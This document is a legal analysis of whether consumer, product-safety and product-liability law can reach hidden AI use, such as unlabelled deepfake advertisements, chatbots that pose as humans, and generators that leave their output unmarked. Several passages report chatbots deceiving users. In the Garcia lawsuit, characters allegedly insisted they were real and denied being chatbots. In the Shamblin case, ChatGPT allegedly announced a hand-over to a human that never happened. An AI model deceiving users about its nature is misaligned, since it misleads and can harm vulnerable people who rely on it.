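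The FTC could also argue that hiding AI use is unfair, which does not require deception. It would have to show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Viewers often cannot detect a good fake, so they may well be unable to avoid the injury. But when the product works as described, proving that the AI itself caused substantial injury is about as hard as proving materiality. The unfairness charge against Rytr also failed, partly because the FTC had shown no likely injury.

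### Misleading omissions in the EU

The EU's equivalent of Section 5 is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Article 7, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and this is likely to make that consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission.

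Under the directive, a "decision" includes whether to keep a product or use a contractual right, as well as whether to buy. Suppose a shop's chatbot, named "Anna", tells a customer that he is not entitled to a refund. If he gives up because he believes an employee has examined his case, the hidden AI has affected his decision. Consumer law could therefore apply to a shop that Article 50 may not cover.

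A trader is anyone who acts for business purposes, or who acts in the name of or on behalf of someone who does. Both the vacuum-cleaner company and its agency meet this definition, even if the company never used the video generator itself. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun does not. The directive also covers businesses outside the EU that target consumers there, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

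The directive is harder to apply to developers because it covers practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A developer that supplies a generator only to agencies does not promote the advertised product to consumers. If it offers consumers its own app, it becomes a trader towards them and is liable for what it tells them, but it is still not liable for what an agency tells viewers.

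As in the United States, a false testimonial is easier to punish than a missing AI label. The directive lists practices that are always unfair, and for these an authority does not have to prove any effect on consumers' decisions. Since 2022 the list has included submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product, or commissioning someone else to do so. A video of an invented customer appears to fit that description, but undisclosed AI use is not itself on the list.

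The AI Act may help with half of the missing proof, that the omitted information was material. Article 7(5) of the directive treats information as material if EU law requires it in advertising or other commercial communication. An authority could argue that this includes the deepfake label, so the agency can't dispute that the label is material. The agency could reply that the AI Act covers all deepfakes and is not a rule about advertising. Even if the authority won that point, it would probably still have to show that the omission was likely to change a decision.

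EU countries must allow fines of up to at least 4% of the trader's turnover, or €2 million if information on turnover is not available, according to EU Monitor. This minimum applies when national authorities act together against a cross-border breach, and it counts turnover in the countries concerned. If all the sales were in those countries, the maximum fines would be at least:

- For an agency with a turnover of €2 million: 4% × €2 million = €80,000, compared with €60,000 under the AI Act if it is an SME.
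- For a vacuum-cleaner company with a turnover of €50 million: 4% × €50 million = €2 million, compared with nothing under Article 50 if it only commissioned the advertisement.

Each country sets its own maximum fine for purely domestic cases. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined the online retailer Deghi €2 million for countdown timers that restarted with the same discounts, according to AGCM (2026). That case involved no AI, but it shows that an authority can impose a substantial fine for misleading shoppers about something other than the product.

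On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all member states. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty specific obligations on digital practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the regulation would protect consumers well from AI agents. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so the directive remains the law.

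### The DeepSeek case

The Italian authority has used consumer law against an AI developer. On 2 April 2025 it opened an investigation into two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, one of which supplies the algorithms for the underlying language model. The authority suspected that they did not warn users clearly enough about "hallucinations", meaning false or invented answers. DeepSeek's only notice in the chat window described the answers as AI-generated and "for reference only", and it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The terms of use, linked at the bottom of the home page, contained a fuller warning.

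AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, quotes at length the competition authority's argument that the omission was material. The authority reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is a commercial decision, which users cannot make properly if they wrongly believe they can rely on the answers. The omission can also affect what they do afterwards, for example with answers about health or money. The authority treated DeepSeek as a trader even though its service was free and the company told the authority that it had run no advertising campaigns in Italy.

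AGCM (2025) closed the case on 16 December 2025 by making DeepSeek's commitments binding, without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. The company had 90 days to add a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another on the registration page and a third inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also agreed to translate its terms of use and to try to reduce hallucinations. If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days.

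The authority closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. The NOVA AI case is closer to the problem of hidden origin because the service offers several chatbots through one interface. Its operator agreed to make clear that it does not combine or process their answers, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). An integrator may therefore have to explain what its product adds to the underlying systems.

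These cases show that consumer law can reach a developer that serves consumers directly but has no offices in Europe. They do not settle whether the law can punish hidden AI use, because DeepSeek's users knew they were using AI and the dispute was about its reliability. The companies also offered commitments, so the authority never had to prove that better warnings would have changed anyone's choice.

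The DeepSeek case also caused a dispute over jurisdiction. The communications regulator, AGCOM, refused to give the opinion that Italian law required the competition authority to request. It classified DeepSeek as an AI search engine under the Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The competition authority replied that web search was only an optional function, and that a chatbot answers "how are you?" with a friendly reply instead of a list of websites. It also argued that consumer law gives way only if another EU rule imposes incompatible obligations. By that reasoning, a business that meets its duties under Article 50 could still face a consumer-law case over the same advertisement.

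### Fines of 10% in the United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the AI Act was passed, so Article 50 does not apply there. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the UK's ban on misleading omissions, on much the same terms as the EU directive, and adds a ban on fake reviews.

Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a business has broken these rules without going to court. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. An agency with a turnover of £2 million could therefore be fined up to £300,000, or 15% of its turnover, and a company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion. The 10% cap is more than three times the AI Act's percentage, but the CMA must first prove a breach of consumer law, and a missing AI label is not automatically a breach.

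### What consumer law adds to a disclosure duty, and what it lacks

| Law | What the authority must show | Maximum penalty | Money for consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A required notice, label or mark is missing | €15 million or 3% of turnover (the lower figure for SMEs) | None |
| US, Section 5 | Material deception, or unfairness | No civil penalty for a first breach | Possible, after further proceedings |
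| US, fake-reviews rule | A false review or testimonial; also knowledge, for a civil penalty | More than $50,000 per violation | Refunds by court order |
| EU, Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An omission likely to change a decision, or a listed practice | At least 4% of turnover in coordinated cases | Compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract |
| UK, 2024 Act | As in the EU | 10% of turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher | Compensation by CMA order |

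Consumer law's general ban on deception covers any type of content, whether a video, a chat reply or a letter, and it will cover types of AI output that do not exist yet. By contrast, the AI Act's labelling duty leaves out most advertising copy, and California's marking duty leaves out text. A tiny label might look like compliance with a disclosure statute, but under consumer law it does not help a business if buyers are still misled.

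In the EU, the buyer can also get money back. Member states must give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. If the viewer can return the vacuum cleaner for the full €200, she does not have to work out how much the AI-generated woman added to its price. She can also claim from the seller, though the remedy will work best when a consumer organisation or an authority acts for many buyers.

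The main weakness of consumer law here is the cost of proof. Under Article 50, an authority can prove a breach by showing that the video is a deepfake and has no label. Under consumer law, it may need a survey for each advertisement, and the agency can commission its own. That expense is reasonable for a national campaign that sold €1 million of vacuum cleaners, but not for thousands of small advertisers with a few generated videos each. Where the authority can prove a false testimonial instead, it will usually choose that charge and not pursue the hidden AI use.

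Consumer law also gives developers little reason to mark their output, because a missing watermark rarely deceives a buyer directly. After Rytr, the FTC is unlikely to pursue a supplier without evidence of what it knew. A supplier that keeps no records and reads no complaints is therefore harder to pursue than one that monitors its customers, unless obvious warning signs gave it reason to know.

Finally, these laws protect people as consumers, so they normally don't cover a fake of a politician that sells nothing, like the Biden robocalls, even if it deceives many voters.

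## Can product-safety and product-liability law be used?

Authorities can use product-safety law against an AI generator that does not mark its output. They can order a company to correct a product, stop supplying it or recall it, even if it has not hurt anyone. Product-liability law lets people claim damages from the makers of a defective product, usually without proving carelessness. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it might help someone who became ill after believing a chatbot was human. It normally does not compensate a viewer who spent €200 because of a fake testimonial. Both kinds of law apply mainly to companies that make AI systems, and only occasionally to businesses that use them.

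### Correcting or withdrawing a generator

Much of the AI Act's enforcement comes from the EU's rules on toys, machinery and other goods. The Act gives market surveillance authorities the powers they already have over those products under a 2019 regulation, and Article 79 adds a procedure for AI systems that put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If such a system breaks the Act, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Article 79 lists a breach of Article 50 as one possible reason. If a missing mark creates no such risk, the authority can still act under the 2019 regulation, which requires only that the product does not conform to EU law, but its order must be proportionate.

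Correction is fairly simple when the generator runs on the developer's own servers. In case A, where the generator adds no mark, the developer would change its software, and every later video would carry the mark without customers having to do anything. Correction is harder when customers run the generator on their own computers, because the developer can offer an update but may be unable to make them install it.

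A recall would also affect agencies that have labelled every video they made, so it makes sense to order a correction first and reserve withdrawal and recall for a developer that misses the deadline. A developer that earns €500 million a year from its generator in the EU would lose about €9.6 million for each week of a full shutdown there. After 32 weeks it would have lost more than €300 million, the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion.

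None of these orders changes the files that the generator has already produced. If it makes a million videos a day and the developer takes the full 15 working days, or three weeks, to add the mark, another 21 million unmarked videos would appear. Unlike a recalled car, which is off the road, an unmarked video can circulate for years after its generator has shut down. A developer that kept digital fingerprints of its past output could add them to its detection tool, which would partly remedy the problem.

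Product-safety orders are a poor fit for case B, where only the agency's label is missing. The testimonial is not an AI system, and withdrawing the generator would punish the developer and its other customers for one agency's omission. The useful order is one that requires the agency to label the video or take it down.

### When the new Product Liability Directive applies

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older generators stay under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.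 A major update can bring an older generator under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

The directive's new definition of a product includes software, whether customers download it or use it online, and whether or not they pay. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but anyone who builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial, so the directive can cover a companion app that charges no money.

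The directive does not treat information as a product, and it does not apply to the content of media files. In the vacuum-cleaner example, the video generator is a product but the testimonial is not. Chat replies are harder to classify. A provider would call a reply information, while an injured user would argue that the chatbot's design produced it. The directive's preamble gives the user some support, because it makes manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour responsible for its harmful behaviour.

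### Who has to pay under the directive

The directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if that component made the finished product defective. A developer that supplies only a model has no obligations under Article 50 but could be liable under this rule.

| Role | Article 50 of the AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
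|---|---|---|
| Integrator that sells a chatbot under its own name | Owes the notice | Liable as manufacturer |
| Developer that supplies only the model | Owes nothing | Liable if the model was a defective component |
| Business that substantially modifies a system | May become its provider | Liable as manufacturer if it then supplies the modified system |
| EU importer of a foreign system | Owes nothing | Liable alongside the manufacturer |
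| Deployer that uses a finished system unchanged | Owes labels for deepfakes and some texts | Normally not liable |

A shop that switches off the AI notice in a licensed chatbot might count as a modifier. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Removing a one-sentence notice from an ordinary customer-service bot would probably not meet the first condition. The shop also avoids liability if the provider built the off switch and allowed customers to use it, because the directive then treats the change as within the manufacturer's control. The provider then remains liable for any resulting defect.

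Claimants can sue the EU importer or authorised representative of a foreign manufacturer. If they cannot identify anyone in the EU who is liable, they can ask a distributor to name such a company or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was providing the product. An app store that clearly names the foreign developer may therefore avoid liability, leaving the user to pursue the developer abroad.

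When several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the injured person can collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a defective model and a badly designed app together cause a loss of €20,000. If the integrator is bankrupt, the model's developer must pay the full €20,000, even if a court would have put most of the blame on the integrator. If both are solvent and the integrator pays, it can seek a share from the developer under national law, unless the developer was a small enterprise when it supplied the model and the integrator agreed to waive that right.

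This rule suits AI products because, as Reed and colleagues observe, a risk can come from how several companies' technologies interact and may appear only once the system is in use. Otherwise, the user would have to work out which company caused what, usually without seeing the companies' contracts or designs. The drawback is that a rich developer can end up paying for an integrator's mistake. The two companies can agree by contract who bears the final cost, but the injured person keeps their claim.

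### What counts as a defect, and what harm counts

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and whom it is for. A missing AI notice is therefore more serious in a companion app for lonely teenagers than in a parcel-tracking bot. Courts also consider a recall by an authority as evidence, but a recall alone does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

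According to the directive's preamble, a company cannot avoid liability simply by warning of every conceivable side effect. A chatbot could display "I am an AI" on every page and still be defective if, for example, it encouraged self-harm, but a liability claim on that ground would not concern hidden AI use.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
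- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

The psychological damage must affect the victim's general state of health, and it could require therapy or treatment. Embarrassment at having confided in a machine would not normally qualify. Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any of these kinds of damage, does not create a claim, and neither does a breach of privacy. If there is qualifying damage, compensation covers the resulting financial losses, such as therapy bills and lost wages. Whether it also covers pain and suffering depends on national law.

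### How the directive helps claimants prove their case

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful, but it has other defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defence would be hard to use for a missing notice, because anyone can see that it is missing.

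If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as conversation logs or safety tests. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage that occurred.

Two further presumptions may help the claimant. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. A person suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how its inner workings make the case difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

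### Does a breach of Article 50 prove a defect?

An injured user could argue that a chatbot should be presumed defective solely because it lacks the notice that Article 50(1) requires. The directive's rule on mandatory safety requirements does not name Article 50, so the outcome depends on how courts interpret "product safety requirements" and what they think Article 50 protects people from.

On a broad reading, the presumption applies. The AI Act is product legislation, enforced by the same authorities as other product rules, and its stated aims include protecting health and safety. According to the directive's preamble, breaking rules on keeping logs can trigger the presumption, even though logs do not directly prevent accidents. A safety requirement therefore need not concern a physical part. A notice also helps people decide how far to trust a chatbot. The European Commission thinks AI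 companions and conversations with children are likely to need reminders, which suggests that protecting vulnerable users is among its concerns.

On a narrow reading, Article 50 is about honesty. The Act classes the article's duties as transparency obligations and reserves most of its detailed safety requirements for high-risk systems. The risks the Commission cites to justify the article include fraud and manipulation, but not illness. Even if the notice is a safety requirement in a general sense, under the directive it must also be intended to prevent the particular risk that came about. A user with depression would have to show that the notice was meant to protect her mental health.

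The broad reading is reasonable for the notice in a companion app, where users who mistake the machine for a person are in obvious danger of becoming emotionally dependent on it. It is much weaker for machine-readable marks, which rarely protect anyone's physical or mental health directly. It does not help when a deployer omits a deepfake label, because the generator may have worked as it should.

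The court could still treat the missing notice as evidence that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if the user loses this argument. Winning it would establish only that the chatbot was defective, and she would still have to prove her illness and its cause.

### Deployers and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

An advertising agency that uses a generator does not manufacture or distribute it, and the directive does not cover services as such. The agency becomes a manufacturer only in special situations, for example if it develops its own generator or puts its name on someone else's. Otherwise, a person harmed by its unlabelled video must rely on claims under contract law, consumer law or national fault-based liability law, which the directive does not affect.

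The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have made fault claims against deployers and providers easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and created a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

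The withdrawal of the proposal matters less for hidden AI use than it may appear. The proposal would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, for example between a careless setting and a wrong medical recommendation. In the vacuum-cleaner case, everyone knows how the video was made. The viewer would still have had to prove that the missing label affected their decision to buy, which is difficult.

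National fault rules therefore still apply, and they differ. French law can in principle compensate any loss caused by fault, including pure economic loss. German law compensates pure economic loss more selectively, for instance when the defendant broke a statute meant to protect the claimant. A German buyer suing the agency would have to argue that the deepfake labelling requirement is meant to protect individual buyers' financial interests, while a French buyer could start from the agency's failure to label the video. Both would still need to show that this failure caused their loss.

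### Warnings, intermediaries and components in US law

The United States has no equivalent directive. Each state has its own product-liability law, developed largely by judges. The most relevant claim is failure to warn, under which a company is liable if it did not warn of a product's dangers and a warning would have prevented the injury. Under Florida law, a person who knew of the danger, or who never read the warnings the company provided, normally loses. A user who already knew that a chatbot was a machine could hardly blame an injury on the lack of an AI disclosure.

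A supplier often has no contact with the end users of its product, so US courts let some suppliers rely on an informed intermediary to warn them. A drug manufacturer, for example, can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that the customer must be knowledgeable and that the supplier must have actually and reasonably relied on that customer to pass on the warning.

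A model developer could use this defence if it told an experienced integrator in its licence to give users an AI notice and the integrator ignored it. The defence would be much weaker if the developer had learned from complaints that the integrator's chatbot was posing as a person, because relying on the integrator would no longer be reasonable. It would not help a developer that runs its own consumer app, because that developer deals with users directly.

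In Florida, a component supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product's design and that integration made the product defective. A developer that sells the same model access to thousands of customers participates less than one whose engineers help design a particular companion app.

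Finally, a claimant can argue "negligence per se", which treats the breach of a statute as negligence in itself. Usually the statute must protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. California's SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, would suit such a claim because it is concerned with the people who talk to these chatbots. An advertising law like New York's would not suit an injury claim, since its purpose is to inform people about performers in advertisements. Whichever theory they choose, claimants also depend on the state's rules for dividing damages. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 50% or 51% of the fault, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

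### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, the company's two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots, which take the form of fictional and other characters. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage the court had to assume that her factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how the app affected him.

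The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that product liability does not apply to ideas or words. Earlier courts had refused to treat the content of video games or Dungeons & Dragons books as products. But a Florida court had accepted the Lyft app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that its design had distracted a driver. The judge likewise treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "uhm".

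A missing interaction notice fits the design side of this distinction well, because whether to display one is a choice about the app. A chatbot's claim to be a real person is harder to classify because it consists of words. Garcia alleged that many of the characters insisted they were real and denied being chatbots. The judge relied on this allegation mainly to allow a claim under Florida's deceptive trade practices law, and accepted for the time being that Sewell had believed in the characters. So the part of the case closest to hidden AI use was a consumer-law claim attached to a product-liability lawsuit.

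The ruling also addressed a large developer's liability for a smaller company's app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was built at Google before Character Technologies' founders left to start the company, and that Google later contributed technology and specialised computing power to the app. The judge found this enough for a claim against Google as a component manufacturer. The claim would have failed if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. Releasing research therefore carries much less risk of liability than helping to build a particular product.

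Character Technologies also invoked the First Amendment. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output was speech. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled, so the case can't resolve these points, and the ruling remains one trial judge's view of a complaint. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early wins may give claimants false hope about how these lawsuits will end.

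### Later chatbot cases

The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco. In the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge agreed on 3 February to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI before one court. The motion for coordination, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed eight of the lawsuits. Five concerned deaths, and four included claims of negligence per se. The proceeding's name does not mean the court has found ChatGPT to be a product. OpenAI calls it a software-based service, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

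In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a judge held that social media platforms were not products but let the claimants sue for negligence. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a federal court in California used a different test in similar litigation, asking how a feature functions instead of whether it is a physical object. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes *Garcia* as part of the same trend. Whether a platform counts as a product may matter less than both sides suggest. In March 2026, while that question was still in dispute, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But a claimant who relies on negligence has to prove carelessness.

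Most of the ChatGPT lawsuits are about what the chatbot said to people who knew they were using AI. *Raine v. OpenAI*, for instance, alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). One allegation in the case over Zane Shamblin's death is closer to hidden AI use. His parents claim that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human, but that no human took over and the chatbot carried on (McGuireWoods, 2025). If this is true, a notice at the start of the conversation that he was talking to AI would not have been enough, because the later message contradicted it.

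Other courts have not settled the matter either. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a lawsuit over a murder-suicide because a parallel state case would not resolve every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

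### The buyer who loses €200

The viewer in the vacuum-cleaner example has almost no product-liability claim in either the EU or the United States. In all three cases, the vacuum cleaner did not injure her or damage anything else she owns, so her loss is purely financial, and the testimonial that misled her is not a product. The missing mark in case A may justify a correction order, but it did not cause any damage that the Product Liability Directive covers.

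US courts reach much the same result through the economic loss rule, which generally bars product-liability claims when a product has caused the buyer only financial loss and leaves the buyer to rely on contract and consumer law. If the vacuum cleaner had caught fire and burned a €3,000 carpet, she would have a claim against its manufacturer because of the fire, regardless of whether the woman who recommended it was real or generated.

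This limit is sensible. If everyone misled by an unlabelled video could sue the developer of the video generator without proving fault, one advertisement could lead to thousands of claims over a tool that did what its customer asked. A viewer who bought the advertised product is better off seeking a refund from the seller under consumer law.

### The user who believed a chatbot was human

Suppose that in 2027 a woman in Spain joins a new companion app. The app's chatbot, "Daniel", tells her that he is an engineer in Lisbon, and the app never discloses that he is a chatbot. After seven months she discovers the truth and develops severe depression, which a psychiatrist diagnoses. Her therapy costs €6,000 and she loses €14,000 in wages.

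Much of her claim under the directive is straightforward. The app is a product, the integrator that sells it is the manufacturer, and a diagnosed depression is compensable damage. She can argue that the missing notice made the app defective, whether or not a presumption based on Article 50 applies. If the integrator used another company's model, that developer may also be liable for the full €20,000, for example if the model tends to claim to be human when users ask. The developer has a good defence if the model would have disclosed that it was AI but the integrator instructed it never to say so.

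Causation is the main obstacle. She must show that she would have acted differently if the app had told her the truth. Many people grow attached to chatbots they know to be artificial, so the company can argue that she would have stayed anyway. She might rebut this with her own messages, for instance if she repeatedly told Daniel that she could never talk to a machine like this. A court could also more easily believe that she would have left if the company had tested a disclosure notice and 40% of new users left when they saw it.

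She must then show that the deception caused her depression. The company may point instead to an earlier illness, a divorce or the loneliness that brought her to the app. The directive's presumption for typical damage relies mainly on similar cases, and few courts have dealt with anything like hers. The rule on technical complexity may not help much either, because the hard question is about her life and choices rather than how the model works.

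In the United States she would face the same questions and possibly another barrier, since many states restrict claims for emotional harm without physical injury. In California she could also sue under SB 243, but she would still have to show that the breach had injured her.

The result changes if a deployer caused the omission. For example, a counselling service might license the chatbot with a working AI notice, then switch the notice off without the provider's permission. The directive would cover the service only if this was a substantial modification and the service then supplied the altered chatbot to its clients. The claimant would have a good argument that the modification was substantial, because making a disclosed chatbot appear to be a human counsellor changes the product's purpose and creates a new risk. If the court disagreed, she would have to sue the service under Spanish contract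 or fault law.

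## Who can prevent hidden AI use, and how easily is it caught?

A developer can mark everything its generator produces if the generator runs on the developer's own servers. Only the deployer knows whether a particular advertisement or article needs a label, and experiments suggest that the deployer often has a reason to leave it out. A developer's failure is also easier for an authority to prove, because anyone can test a generator repeatedly for missing marks, while it is much harder to prove that one unmarked video or text came from AI.

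### How many generators mark their output?

In the most detailed audit, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the marking duties applied. They made at least two images with each, normally one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata and known watermarks, and read each system's documentation and any published code. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), though five of these marked only some of their images.

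Companies that had built their own model did much better than the rest:

| Type of system | Tested | With a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker's own app | 10 | 8 |
| App that uses another company's model over the internet | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| App that runs an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Marks that model makers added to images in their own apps often did not carry over to other companies' apps built on the same models. Those companies could have added metadata or a watermark to the finished image, but most did not. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies had their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping them out of the data used to train future models. Developers of small apps have less to gain, and their customers may prefer images without signs of AI.

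Even fewer systems, only nine, added a visible label, and in five of these the user could remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute this to the effect on users' experience, not to cost or technical difficulty.

The audit may have missed some marks, because a company can use a watermark that only its own software can read. It also could not measure compliance, since nobody had to comply yet. After the EU and Californian duties began in August 2026, the online publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 large companies with image, video or audio generators, including Google, OpenAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and the avatar company Synthesia. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator. Whether the marks were missing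 or the tools could not read them, an outsider could not reliably confirm where an image came from.

Text watermarking is further behind. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking by commercial models as limited but growing, and most common for images. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Google introduced a text watermark in 2024 and Anthropic followed later, while OpenAI built one but did not release it.

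### What happens to a mark after publication

Metadata can disappear without anyone intending to hide anything. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, explains that it may be lost when someone uploads an image or takes a screenshot. Social networks often strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. Six of the 19 systems with marks in the 2025 audit relied on metadata alone.

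A watermark in an image's pixels survives a screenshot. According to TechInformed, it can also help software find a copy, stored elsewhere, of the metadata that the screenshot removed. This is a good reason for the Code of Practice to require both watermarks and metadata.

Text watermarks are more fragile because they are statistical patterns in word choice, which every edit weakens. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, add that unmarked human writing can resemble machine output, and that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. They propose that detectors be able to return "inconclusive" as well as yes or no. An authority that followed this advice would not treat a faint signal as proof of AI use, or a missing signal as evidence that a person wrote the text.

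Even when a mark survives, platforms do not always act on it. For an audit published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or one in seven.

Some of these failures began with the developer. Meta did not seem to add signed metadata to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although it helps lead the industry group that promotes the standard. By contrast, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. The device used for uploading also affected the labelling, and neither the developer nor most advertisers would think to check it.

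The platforms other than Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. But in case B, where the generator marks the vacuum-cleaner testimonial and the agency adds no label, viewers could not rely on the platform to warn them.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release their models openly, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. This weakens the developer's control even if its watermark is good. Most of the marks in the 2025 audit came from a separate step after the model had made the image. A person who builds an app on the downloaded model can leave that step out, perhaps without noticing. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open image models, both used a freely available watermark, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect it in many apps that relied on their models.

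After an open release, the developer does not know who has a copy of the model or what they make with it, so it usually can't repair a faulty mark for everyone, keep logs or close the account of an agency that publishes fake testimonials. California's procedure for licensees that disable a mark is little help when the developer cannot identify those licensees.

Building the watermark into the model would give the developer back some control, because users would have to remove the mark deliberately, whereas now they often have to add it. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making techniques for tracing models withstand later changes to those models is an open problem.

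Sites such as Hugging Face could refuse to host models that produce unmarked images. This might be quite effective, since a few developers supply the models behind a large share of image apps. It would not affect copies people have already downloaded, and Rijsbosch and colleagues expect smaller models to make it easier to generate images at home.

Releasing a model openly does not reduce the deployer's control. The agency knows that it generated the woman in its testimonial, whether it used a website or a computer in its office.

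### What only the deployer knows

The developer of the video generator sees, at most, a request for a clip of a woman of about 50 praising a vacuum cleaner. It does not know what the clip is for, who will see it, or whether the agency will add a caption during editing.

A developer that wanted to label only deepfakes would need software to judge every request, which Rijsbosch and colleagues think small companies would find difficult. It could label everything instead, but might then lose customers to competitors that ignore the rules. Several large developers refuse some requests, such as pictures of Donald Trump. That prevents certain deepfakes of famous people, but not pictures of an invented customer, whom no filter could recognise.

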